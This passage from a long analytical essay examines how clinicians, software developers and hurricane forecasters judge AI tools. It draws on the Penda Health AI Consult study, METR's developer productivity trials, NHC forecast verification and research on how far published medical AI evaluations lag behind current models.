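At first, seeing the alerts made almost no difference. When Penda's staff watched officers at work, they found that slow software often delivered the alert too late. Some officers also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, and few people want to call a patient back to take away a prescription. Before these observations, distrust had seemed a likely explanation, because the staff had reviewed the red alerts and judged most of them to be good.

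Penda then made several changes within a few weeks. Its engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds, and its staff rewrote the AI's instructions to remove unhelpful alerts. From March, respected colleagues at each clinic coached the officers every week. Managers also told each officer how often they left visits in red and how this compared with others, which surprised many officers.

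The share of visits left in red then fell by about half, to 20%. Roughly half of that fall came from officers avoiding the alert, and half from officers responding to it. At the start, about 83 visits were left in red for every 100 that began in red. If that ratio had held, the fall in first alerts from 45% to 35% would have reduced the share left in red only to about 29%, so officers also resolved more of the alerts they received. This split is approximate because some visits turned red only later.

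The records therefore show that clinicians can change how they respond to an AI within weeks, but not that they do so from experience alone. The officers who saw alerts had a month of practice before the coaching began, with little effect. Penda also made the software faster and the alerts better at about the time coaching began, so nobody can tell how much of the change came from coaching. The officers who left the most visits in red slipped back towards the end of the study.

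An officer who left a visit in red was sometimes right to do so. Korom and colleagues had 108 physicians look for errors in the records of 5,666 visits without telling them about the AI. The table includes visits to both groups, so in some visits the officer never saw the colour.

| Final colour | Visits with a treatment error | Visits with a diagnostic error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 68% | 46% |
| Yellow | 54% | 35% |
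| Green | 34% | 21% |

The physicians found no treatment error in about a third of the visits left in red for treatment, so some of the officers in those visits probably had good reasons to reject the advice. One officer complained that the AI kept flagging injections even after the officer had recorded that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down.

A green tick meant that the AI had flagged no concerns, but the physicians found a treatment error in a third of the visits that ended in green. An officer who took the tick as proof that the treatment was right would have relied on it too much. The error rates are rough because the physicians often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error.

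Officers' opinions of AI Consult were a poor guide to their behaviour. In the first two weeks, they gave a thumbs-up to about 87% of the responses they rated, but left nearly as many visits in red as colleagues who saw no alerts. At the end of the study, all 36 officers who answered a survey said the AI improved their care. Another 21 who had used it did not answer, and officers rated only one response in eight, so those who liked the tool may have been more likely to give their views.

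Patients probably received somewhat better care. From March, officers who saw the alerts made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues who did not. In the first month, the reductions were only 6% and 4%, which chance could explain. However, the physicians judged written records, and officers with the AI wrote longer notes, so some of the apparent improvement could be better record-keeping. OpenAI funded the study and helped to analyse it.

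During the first month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit in which AI Consult produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Penda could not establish whether the officer saw them, because the software did not yet display alerts reliably. In a log of overrides, that visit would look the same as one in which an officer read the alerts and rejected them.

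Penda's clinics later took part in a larger randomized trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, which included 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers between April and July 2025. According to the NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre, the AI improved the quality of clinical decisions but did not significantly change patients' short-term outcomes. ReachMD reports that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the AI and 2.0% without it.

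The trial could have missed a worthwhile benefit because so few treatments failed. To detect a fall in the failure rate from 2.0% to 1.5%, it would have needed about 10,800 patients in each group by the usual sample-size formula. The trial also began four days after the first study ended. If some officers in its control group had already learned from AI Consult which mistakes to avoid, the difference between the groups would have been smaller.

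Clinical officers may judge an AI tool by single cases. In *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (NPR, 2026), Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, describes a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. She would have sent him home, but a yellow alert from the tool prompted her to listen to his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. An officer might remember such a case for years, but one correct alert should barely change her estimate of the AI's accuracy.

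### How radiologists learn an AI's typical errors

For *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026) interviewed 11 radiologists in Thailand who had used AI for chest X-rays every day for four years. They also interviewed 10 people who develop such systems.

Several radiologists said they first form their own diagnosis from the X-ray, then check what the AI has marked and return to the image wherever the two disagree. Over time, they learn which findings the AI often gets wrong and recheck those more carefully, while moving faster through findings it handles well. They know, for example, that the AI can mistake nipple shadows and heart monitor leads for disease.

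This trust is specific in the way Lee and See recommended, because it differs between findings. Someone can also know an AI well in this way without knowing its overall accuracy. A radiologist may not know whether the system is right 85% or 92% of the time but still know that a mark over a nipple means nothing.

These radiologists see far more cases than most users of AI. They read about 31 chest X-rays a day, or 155 in a five-day week, while the earlier calculations assumed 20 checked cases a week. If they learned the right answer every time, they could detect a fall in errors from 10% to 5% after less than three weeks with each version. But they can usually check the AI only against their own reading. They can see at once that the AI has flagged a nipple by mistake, but not that both they and the AI have missed a tumour, so they probably know more about the AI's false alarms than about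 the disease it overlooks.

An update could make this detailed knowledge out of date, as it did for the workers who had learned where Marvin failed. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong did not study updates, but the radiologists wanted to know how well the AI performed on each finding and to have a quick way to report recurring errors to developers.

Most of the people interviewed thought that doctors more often trusted AI too little than too much, and they blamed caution, pride and the extra work. One developer said that doctors reject any system that adds steps, which is underreliance but need not involve distrust. Some radiologists also described overreliance, particularly among new graduates and doctors who were afraid to contradict the AI. These are all opinions, and all 11 radiologists were still using AI after four years. Radiologists who had given up on it might have answered differently.

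### Why lost skill would make an AI harder to judge

The radiologists' routine works only if their own reading is good. When a clinician does not learn the right answer, her agreement with the AI is her main evidence of its reliability, and that evidence weakens as her skill declines.

Suppose a physician answers a yes-or-no question about each patient, such as whether an X-ray shows pneumonia, before she looks at the AI's answer. Her errors and the AI's are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if she is right with probability q and the AI with probability p,

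agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

An update then raises the AI's accuracy from 70% to 90%. The table shows how much their agreement changes and how many cases she needs with each version to detect the change. The case counts come from the same sample-size formula as before.

| What she compares the AI with | Agreement with old version | Agreement with new version | Cases per version |
|---|---|---|---|
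| The correct answer | 70% | 90% | about 59 |
| Her own judgement, right 80% of the time | 62% | 74% | about 233 |
| Her own judgement, right 70% of the time | 58% | 66% | about 573 |
| Her own judgement, right 60% of the time | 54% | 58% | about 2,411 |

At 20 cases a week, the physician who is right 80% of the time needs about 12 weeks with each version to notice this very large improvement. If her accuracy falls to 70%, she needs 29 weeks. She would find it equally hard to notice the AI getting worse, so a physician's loss of skill can prolong both unjustified distrust and unjustified trust.

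Her mistakes would also bias her opinion of the AI. If she assumes she is right whenever they disagree, she will think the new version is 74% accurate when her own accuracy is 80%, but only 58% accurate when her own accuracy is 60%. A physician who knows her skill has declined might make the opposite mistake and defer to the AI whenever they disagree. She would then have no way to discover its errors on her own.

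The best-known evidence that AI erodes skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues published the study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in August 2025. Four Polish centres had introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, but their doctors still performed some examinations without it. In the three months before they had the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI.

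These were experienced doctors, and a drop of six percentage points is large. Critics replied that the doctors had also become busier. The total number of colonoscopies in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first three months to 1,382 in the next three, so tiredness or haste could explain some of the missed growths. The patients in the two periods may also have differed, and the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI.

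Another result supports the critics. In the later period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the earlier period. Unless the AI made doctors worse even while they were using it, something else must have changed between the two periods. The study is a good reason to look for loss of skill, but weak evidence of its size.

Even if the AI caused the whole drop, the doctors may have lost attention more than skill. A doctor used to seeing a box around each growth may search less actively when no boxes appear. She might recover within days of being reminded to search, whereas a doctor who can no longer recognise a flat adenoma would need retraining. Three months of records cannot distinguish between these explanations.

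The Penda officers seemed to gain skill. By the end of the study, they made fewer of the mistakes that caused a red alert, even before the AI commented. This may be partly because they had learned what to write in the notes to avoid an alert. But they also made each decision before hearing what was wrong with it, which is a common way to learn. They had to write down a history, diagnosis and treatment before the AI reviewed each one, whereas the colonoscopy software marks growths as the doctor searches.

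In the AMA's 2026 survey of American physicians, 70% were concerned that AI would reduce the skills of medical students and residents, but only 28% were concerned about their own skills. Among physicians in the first ten years of their careers, 35% were concerned about their own skills, compared with 21% of those with more than 30 years in practice. Early-career physicians are also the heaviest users of OpenEvidence, and many will have to judge new versions of AI with skills they developed while using the old ones.

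## Software developers and weather forecasters

Doctors often learn late, or never, whether an AI's advice was right (see "What theory predicts when feedback is missing and beliefs are wrong"). Software developers can run AI-written code within minutes, and hurricane forecasters learn within five days how far off a five-day forecast was. If slow feedback is the main reason professionals misjudge AI, these two groups should judge it better than doctors do.

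### Developers who thought AI had saved them time

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The 16 open-source developers in the trial had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix, which took about two hours each, and predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI for that task.

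The trial ran from February to June 2025. When they could use AI, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The table converts the results to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Source of the figure | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | 61 |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | 62 |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 76 |
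| Developers' estimate after the trial | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had saved them 20%, but they took 19% longer with it. The margin of error runs from 2% to 39% longer, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain, but even a 2% slowdown is far from a 20% saving.

The developers misjudged the effect of AI, but they had a fair idea of which tasks would take long. Their time forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it.

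The 44% of developers who had used Cursor before were slowed about as much as the rest, so inexperience with it doesn't seem to explain the slowdown. Developers also didn't clearly improve over their first 30 to 50 hours with it. The one developer with more than 50 hours seemed to be faster with AI, but a second developer later told the researchers that he had misreported his experience and also had more than 50 hours. When his tasks were included, the gain disappeared.

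The developers' knowledge of the code probably mattered more. AI slowed them more on the kinds of tasks they had often done, and they found it most helpful with unfamiliar ones. Becker and colleagues therefore warn against applying the result to beginners or small new projects.

### Why fast feedback did not correct them

The developers do not seem to have overestimated the AI's accuracy. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, three quarters said they read every line of AI-written code, and all said they had to change some of it. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of developers, 46% did not trust AI output, according to a blog post by Dubach, and 66% named answers that were almost right as their main frustration.

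A developer can judge an AI's accuracy well by running and reading its code, and still misjudge its benefit. To judge the benefit, she has to compare the time she spent on a task with the time she would have spent without AI, and she never learns the second because she does each task only once. The 36 clinical officers in Nairobi who said that AI Consult improved their care faced the same difficulty.

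A developer could find out whether AI saves her time by tossing a coin before each task to decide whether to use it, as in the trial. Given how much task times varied in the trial, she would need about 38 tasks with AI and 38 without it to tell a 20% time saving from a 19% loss, with the usual 80% power. At two hours each, those tasks would take about four weeks of full-time work. Each developer in the trial completed about 15 tasks. Without the coin toss, comparing her AI tasks with her other tasks could mislead her, because she would probably choose AI for the tasks that suit it.

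After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor. This may have been reasonable even if the tool made them slower, because some of them found that working with AI took less effort.

### Newer tools and developers who would not work without them

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools. METR (2026) reports results for 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Margin of error |
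|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| 10 of the same developers in the second trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new developers in the second trial | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, wrongly describes the estimate for the original developers as essentially unchanged. The estimate had gone from a slowdown to a speed-up of about the same size.

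METR considers the new figures very weak evidence, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also made recruitment harder.

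The missing developers and tasks are likely to be those with the most to gain from AI, so the true speed-up was probably larger than the table shows. Research on trust has this problem more generally, because the people who trust an AI most are the least willing to join a trial that could show they are wrong, and such trials become harder to run as trust spreads.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026 about how AI affected their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times what it would be without AI. Part of the difference probably comes from tasks that people do only because AI makes them quick, such as building an attractive but unnecessary dashboard.

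METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They knew about the earlier trial, which may have made their estimates more accurate or only more modest. The survey cannot show which, because nobody measured the respondents' actual output, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

Another study suggests similar caution among METR staff. METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 records of seven employees' work with Claude Code, a coding agent, and estimate how long the same tasks would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 13. Several of the employees made their own estimates for a few days, all lower than the model's. The researcher treats the model's figures as an upper limit, partly because the model usually overestimated how long people would have taken.

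By late 2026, there was stronger evidence of a real benefit. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

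A developer who believed throughout 2025 that AI saved her a fifth of her time may have been badly wrong in March and about right in December, only because the tools had improved. A colleague who read about the 19% slowdown that July and gave up AI for good would have underestimated the later tools.

Some of the drawbacks also affect other people. *Vibe Coding* cites Faros AI data on 22,000 developers showing that individual gains persisted up to May 2026 while review time, bugs and incidents grew several times faster. A colleague may spend the afternoon reviewing code that the developer saw running within minutes.

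### How hurricane forecasters took up AI

The US National Hurricane Center forecasts each storm's position and strongest winds every six hours, up to five days ahead. After the season, its staff compare every forecast with their best reconstruction of what the storm did. In 2025, the center's forecasters used AI models in live operations for the first time (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026, *Forecast Verification Report*).

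The best performer was Google DeepMind's hurricane model, which appeared in June 2025. It learned patterns from past weather, whereas older models calculate a storm's path from the physics of the atmosphere. Google's engineers developed it with scientists at the hurricane centre and Colorado State University, according to Michigan Public (2025). The table shows the average error in a storm's predicted position, in nautical miles. For each ocean, both columns cover the same forecasts. These exclude the first two Atlantic storms and the first five Pacific ones because DeepMind's model was not yet available.

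| Time ahead | Official forecast, Atlantic | DeepMind, Atlantic | Official forecast, eastern Pacific | DeepMind, eastern Pacific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 2 days | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 3 days | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 5 days | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

Cangialosi and colleagues write that DeepMind's model "slightly outperformed" the official Atlantic forecasts up to three days ahead. At three days, the model's error was 18% smaller. The advantage looks slight on the skill scale the researchers use, where the official forecasts scored 72% and the model 77%. That scale measures improvement over a simple formula based on a storm's current motion and the history of past storms. A forecaster who read only the word "slightly" might give the model too little weight.

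The model did less well at predicting wind strength. Its average error three days ahead matched the official forecast's in the Atlantic, at 14.6 knots, but was larger in the eastern Pacific, at 12.9 knots against 10.5. Forecasters therefore had reason to trust the model more for a storm's path than for its strength.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts ran an AI model alongside its physics-based one in the same season. The AI model predicted hurricane tracks better but showed no skill at predicting intensity, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). The physics-based model also had little or no skill at predicting intensity, according to the hurricane centre's scores.

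### Turning scores into weights

Forecasters at the hurricane centre have long combined models, and some of their methods adjust the weights automatically. One of these, known as HCCA, weights its component models by their past performance and tries to correct their usual biases. A simplified version shows how a season's scores can become a weight. If two models' errors are unrelated and neither model is biased, the best weight for the first is roughly

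weight = (error of the second)² / [(error of the first)² + (error of the second)²].

In three-day forecasts for the Atlantic, DeepMind's model had an average error of 66.5 nautical miles, compared with 102.7 for the European physics-based model. If the two forecasts were averaged with weights based on these errors, DeepMind's would get about 70%. At five days, the errors were 173.1 and 174.5, so its weight would be about 50%. These weights can change without forecasters changing their minds about AI.

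The official forecast still depends on human judgement, and the scores do not show how much weight each forecaster gave to DeepMind's model. CMM's *Best Hurricane Forecasts of 2025 Used AI* (2025) summarises a CNN report in which forecasters credited the model with a breakthrough in predicting rapid changes in intensity. Their praise concerns the model's usefulness, not how far they moved their own forecasts towards it. Nobody knows what the same forecasters would have predicted without the model, so the verification report cannot confirm their praise, and they could be as wrong about the model's benefit as the software developers were about the benefit of their AI tools.

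In hindsight, forecasters would have done better to copy DeepMind's track for the first three days of their Atlantic forecasts. But in August 2025 the model had only a few weeks of live results, so this doesn't prove that they relied on it too little. Forecasters also try not to change a predicted track sharply every six hours, because people plan evacuations around it.

Even the full season was a small sample. The three-day Atlantic comparison used 103 forecasts from at most 11 storms, and forecasts for the same storm tend to have similar errors. If the intracluster correlation were 0.3, the 103 forecasts would provide only about as much information as 29 independent ones. A single storm could also give an exaggerated impression of a model's skill. DeepMind's model performed far better than the other individual models for Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica that October, according to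 slides from NOAA, the centre's parent agency.

Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) reports that James Franklin, a retired senior forecaster at the centre, had shared preliminary scores by early November, about five months after the model appeared. The official report followed on 30 March 2026, and the centre planned to review which models belonged in its combined forecasts before the next season. It also planned to keep using DeepMind's model alongside traditional ones while evaluating its long-term consistency, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *National Hurricane Center utilizes AI for storm tracking*.

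In September 2026, Franklin's scores again put DeepMind's model ahead of the official track forecasts in both oceans, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). The forecasters may still have been giving the model too little weight, or the model may have improved as fast as they adjusted. By then Google was also displaying tracks from a newer, experimental system, WeatherNext 3, which the 2025 scores do not cover.

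### Allowing for hard cases

A fair score also has to allow for how difficult the cases were. In the Atlantic in 2025, the average official error in wind strength three days ahead was 15.8 knots, 45% above the average for the previous five years. But the season's storms were unusually hard to predict, so the error of the simple baseline formula rose even more, by 65%. Measured against that baseline, the official forecasts improved from 43% skill to 50%. Someone who saw only the rise in the official error might have blamed the new AI models.

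Clinicians rarely have such a baseline. If a hospital's AI aid makes more errors in the winter after an update, the new version may be worse or the patients may be harder to diagnose. To help tell which, the hospital could apply a simple, unchanging diagnostic rule to the same patients and see whether the rule's error rate rose as well.

### Comparison with medicine

| | Clinicians | Software developers | Hurricane forecasters |
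|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of feedback | Minutes to years, and sometimes none | Minutes for whether code runs, longer for hidden bugs | 12 hours to 5 days |
| Clarity of the right answer | Often disputed, even among experts | Clear when a test fails, less clear for quality | Clear for a storm's position, less so for its winds |
| Public scoring of everyday work | Rare | Rare | Every season |
| Cost of error | Harm to a patient, sometimes irreversible | Often only time, but serious if a fault reaches users | Missed or needless evacuations |

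The developers show that fast feedback is not always enough to keep professionals' beliefs accurate. They learned within minutes whether code worked and within hours how long a task had taken, but this didn't show them how long the task would have taken without AI. After months in the trial, they were still wrong about whether AI made them faster or slower.

The forecasters' feedback was slower, but it let them compare models, because every model had predicted the same storm at the same time and the National Hurricane Center scored them all by the same rule. The center also publishes the errors of individual Atlantic forecasts back to 1970, so outsiders can check its record. By contrast, when a doctor follows an AI's advice, usually nobody records what other systems would have recommended for the same patient.

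These cases cannot establish that public scoring kept forecasters' trust in line with the model's reliability. METR measured developers' beliefs, while the hurricane centre measured the accuracy of its forecasts, so there is no measure of forecasters' trust to compare with the developers'. Unlike the developers, the forecasters had combined competing models for years before AI arrived, and some of their colleagues had helped develop DeepMind's model. That model also did well from its first season, so forecasters had no earlier distrust of it to overcome and had not seen an update make it worse.

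A comparison within medicine would be more informative, because the groups compared could have similar training and employers. Radiologists who read scans for suspected appendicitis can learn from the surgeon within a day or two whether they were right, while those who read screening mammograms may wait years to learn of a missed cancer. Researchers could ask both groups to estimate their AI's accuracy before and after an update, and check whether the first group's estimates follow the change more closely.

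## How far published evidence trails current models

Few professionals can test an AI model thoroughly themselves, and clinicians' own cases reveal most changes too slowly (see "How quickly an observer could learn that an AI has changed"). Clinicians therefore depend on published studies, and on the reviews and guidelines that summarise them. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026), for example, reviews studies from 2025 to help clinicians and health systems recognise real progress. But a review can cover only models that researchers have tested. When *Science* published Brodeur and colleagues' comparison of o1 with emergency physicians in April 2026, o1 was already 16 months old. Even a careful reader of old evidence can therefore trust a current model too little or too much.

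### Eighteen months behind

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, measured the delay in 11,628 records from PubMed, the main index of medical research, published between January 2023 and June 2026. They define evaluation lag as the time between the release of the newest model a study names and the study's publication. They count it in quarters of a year:

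lag = quarter of publication − quarter of the newest release.

Published evidence trailed current models by an average of 1.33 quarters (about four months) at the start of 2023 and 6.08 quarters (about eighteen months) in the second quarter of 2026. A new model family replaces the old one every six to nine months, by one estimate, so eighteen months is two or three generations.

Some of this rise would have happened even if researchers had kept choosing the same models, because a model with no successors in its family gets one quarter older every quarter. To allow for this, Bin Tareaf and colleagues calculated what would have happened if researchers had kept the mix of model families they were using in 2023. The average lag would then have grown by 0.753 quarters per quarter and reached 10.92. It actually grew by 0.329, so moving to newer models offset

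1 − 0.329 / 0.753 = 56%

of the drift. Researchers were updating their choice of models, but at little more than half the speed they needed to stop falling further behind.

The figure of 6.08 is uncertain because Bin Tareaf and colleagues identified models by searching titles and abstracts for their names, which gave a lag for only 5,775 records. Their published search rules count the bare name "ChatGPT" as GPT-3.5, whose last release they date to early 2023. A 2026 study of "ChatGPT" may well have used GPT-5, but this rule would give it a lag of about three years. Even "ChatGPT-4o" counts as GPT-3.5 unless the abstract also gives the model's name separately. More than 2,000 records named ChatGPT or GPT-3.5, so such misclassification could raise the average considerably.

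The list of release dates ends in 2025, which makes studies of the newest models from 2026 look up to two quarters more out of date than they are. Other choices make the lag look too short. A study that names GPT-4 is counted as testing the newest GPT-4 release available at publication, even if the researchers tested the original. If every study had used the earliest release in its family, the lag would have grown twice as fast. Among studies of model families with releases since the start of 2024, which avoid the ChatGPT problem, the lag still grew by about three quarters over the whole period. The gap has probably widened, but its exact size is less certain than a figure with two decimal places suggests.

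*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) compared the models tested in 18,574 papers on medicine, law, coding, education and science with the best model available at the time of each test. It used a scale that combines many benchmarks, on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 142.0 and the newer Claude Opus 4.5 scores 149.9. The typical paper's model was 10.45 points behind the best, and the gap grew by about four points a year. Most papers did not give a test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually had to estimate it. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score, the typical gap was only 3.52 points.

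They also estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general instead of the model tested. In their hypothetical example, researchers test GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, with no reasoning mode or web search. The abstract concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper repeats this as a fact about AI. A clinician who reads both reasonably becomes more sceptical of AI diagnosis. She can't discount the result for its age without knowing which model was tested.

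### Why randomized trials look furthest behind

Randomized trials are usually the strongest evidence that a treatment or tool works. Only 84 of the 11,628 records were randomized trials, and 58 of those named a model in the title or abstract. The table compares these trials with other kinds of publication. Bin Tareaf and colleagues measured differences in lag relative to other empirical studies, adjusting for publication date. They call a model family discontinued if its developer released nothing new in it after 2023.

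| Type of publication | Difference in median lag | Named only discontinued families | Identified the version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized trials | 4.6 quarters older | 62.1% | 50.0% |
| Reviews | 3.5 quarters older | 64.8% | 36.9% |
| Comparisons of models | 1.1 quarters newer | 24.9% | 83.4% |
| Preprints | 1.1 quarters newer | 15.6% | 77.3% |

The difference of 4.6 quarters, or about 14 months, depends on using medians. More than half of the trials named a discontinued model family, so the median trial is one of these. By average, trials were only 1.57 quarters older, and this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

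Bin Tareaf and colleagues searched only titles and abstracts, and half of the trials did not identify the model version there. The full papers may identify it more often. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an audit of 159 papers from leading medical journals in which 96.9% gave a model version, but only about half gave the date the researchers queried it. The date matters because a developer can change a model without changing its name.

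Bin Tareaf and colleagues argue that the trials' long lag is due more to researchers' choice of model than to the one to two years trials take from design to publication. Among studies of model families still in development, the lag for trials differed from that of the reference group by just 0.02 quarters, or about two days. If slowness were the main cause, they reason, trials of these models should also have been further behind.

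That comparison could miss much of the delay it was meant to detect, because it credits each study with the newest release in its model family. For example, the GPT-4 trial on managing patients enrolled physicians from November 2023 to April 2024 and appeared in February 2025. The comparison credits it with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, after enrolment had ended. This gives a lag of three quarters, but the actual lag was between five and eight, depending on which version of GPT-4 the physicians used. Half of the 22 trials named GPT-4, so the same error could affect many of them. The sample is small, but the margin of error is about half a quarter either way, which seems precise enough to rule out a long delay if the models are dated correctly.

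Sorting trials by whether they tested a current or discontinued model family can also make publication delay look like a choice to test an old model. For example, a trial of ChatGPT that began in February 2023 and was published in 2025 would count as testing a discontinued family, even though GPT-3.5 was ChatGPT's newest model when the trial began. If a later trial used GPT-4o but called it "ChatGPT" in the abstract, the reporting is at fault, not the choice of model.

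Some researchers choose models that are already behind. In the 746 papers with known test dates, the typical model trailed the best one available on the day of the test, before any publication delay. But those papers come from five fields, and most are not trials. To separate the effect of model choice from that of delay in trials, researchers could take each trial's start date from a public registry and check which models were available that day.

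Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest that trials either commit to the newest model at registration or treat the model as a replaceable part of the system they test. A trial that switched models midway would stay more current, but its main result would be an average over several versions. A reliable result for each of three versions would require about three times as many patients. The average would still help a hospital decide whether to adopt an AI service that it expects the supplier to keep updating.

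### A medical AI overtaken before publication

On 17 June 2026, *Nature* published two studies of medical AI systems built on models that newer ones had replaced. One system, MIRA, used GPT-4o and o1-preview. It correctly diagnosed 87.8% of 311 emergency cases, compared with 78.1% for experienced specialists, according to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*.

The other system was Google's AMIE, which holds text conversations with patients over several visits. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) compared it with 21 primary care physicians on 100 invented cases, with actors playing the patients. One part of AMIE talked to the patient while another searched clinical guidelines and wrote a treatment plan. Specialists judged AMIE's overall plan appropriate after 95% of first visits, versus 72%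 for the physicians.

AMIE ran on Gemini 1.5 Flash, from a generation Google introduced in early 2024. By June 2026, Google had released Gemini 2.0, 2.5 and 3. Liévin and colleagues found that their two-part design improved most aspects of how AMIE took a patient's history with Gemini 1.5 Flash, but added little or nothing with Gemini 2.5 Flash. On a test of drug knowledge, newer general-purpose models scored about as well as AMIE, although they received the relevant drug labels and AMIE had to find them.

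The newer models did not overturn the main result, that an AI could match physicians on these cases, but they weakened the argument for a specialised system. A hospital that read only the main result might pay for a complicated product when a newer general model would do about as well. The evidence for this is weaker than for the main result, because software simulated and graded the conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

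More than half of the lag came between preprint and journal publication. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* appeared as a preprint in March 2025, when the Gemini 1.5 generation was about four quarters old. That generation was nine quarters old when *Nature* published the paper. Under their rule, Bin Tareaf and colleagues would treat a study that named only "Gemini" as a study of Gemini 3 and record a lag of two quarters.

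### When an old result still counts

A study of how people use AI may stay relevant after the models it tested are no longer in use. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial in which 1,298 members of the British public read medical scenarios, identified the likely condition and decided what to do, such as going to hospital. Those who could consult a chatbot did no better than those who used a search engine or their own judgement.

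The trial used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. The *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose objected that these models were out of date, according to Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up*. By then, OpenAI had moved ChatGPT to GPT-5.2.

More medical knowledge alone would probably not have changed the result. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that the chatbots identified the condition 95% of the time when researchers gave them the scenarios directly, but less than 35% of the time when people described the scenarios in conversation. Participants often did not know which details to mention, and they struggled to tell good advice from bad. If the ratio between the two figures had stayed the same, a chatbot that was right 100% of the time would have raised the 35% only to about 37%.

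Newer models could still do better in a conversation. If a man reported a sudden headache, a chatbot could ask whether his neck was stiff and get the missing detail even if he didn't know it was relevant. So the finding that people leave out important information may still hold for newer models, but how much those omissions matter depends on how well the model asks questions.

Some findings about trust also depend less than others on which AI model was studied. The system neglect that Massey and Wu described in 2005 does not depend on any AI model. By contrast, nurses and physicians in the vignette experiment could accept a larger share of wrong advice from a newer model if its errors were more plausible. METR's finding that AI slowed experienced developers also became outdated quickly, but developers may still find it hard to judge how much time AI saves them.

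Even a finding about a model's accuracy can hold for several releases. In one part of *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), three OpenAI models judged how urgently 112 psychiatric cases needed care. GPT-4o was right in 42.0% of cases, GPT-5 in 45.5% and GPT-5.4 in 42.9%, differences that chance could easily explain. The GPT-4o result would therefore have been a fair guide to how the newer models did on this test. But in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, the share of answers that followed clinical guidelines rose from 74.8% with Gemini 3 Flash to 83.1% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Relying on the older model's result would have overstated the newer one's failure rate by about half.

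Readers who assume that every old result is wrong can dismiss any evidence they dislike. epocrates, a medical reference service, describes a paper that set aside a review of 83 studies because 80 of them used older versions of ChatGPT. The review had found no clear advantage for AI. Yet the models in the paper's own evidence were largely outdated too. The physician Prasad (2026) called a comparison of medical AI tools obsolete when it appeared in June 2026, because the last tests were in February. If four months were enough to discard a study, almost no published study could change anyone's mind about AI. It is more useful to ask whether anyone has shown that the newer model fixes the particular failure an old study found, or that it still succeeds where the older model did.

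### Whether benchmark scores can fill the gap

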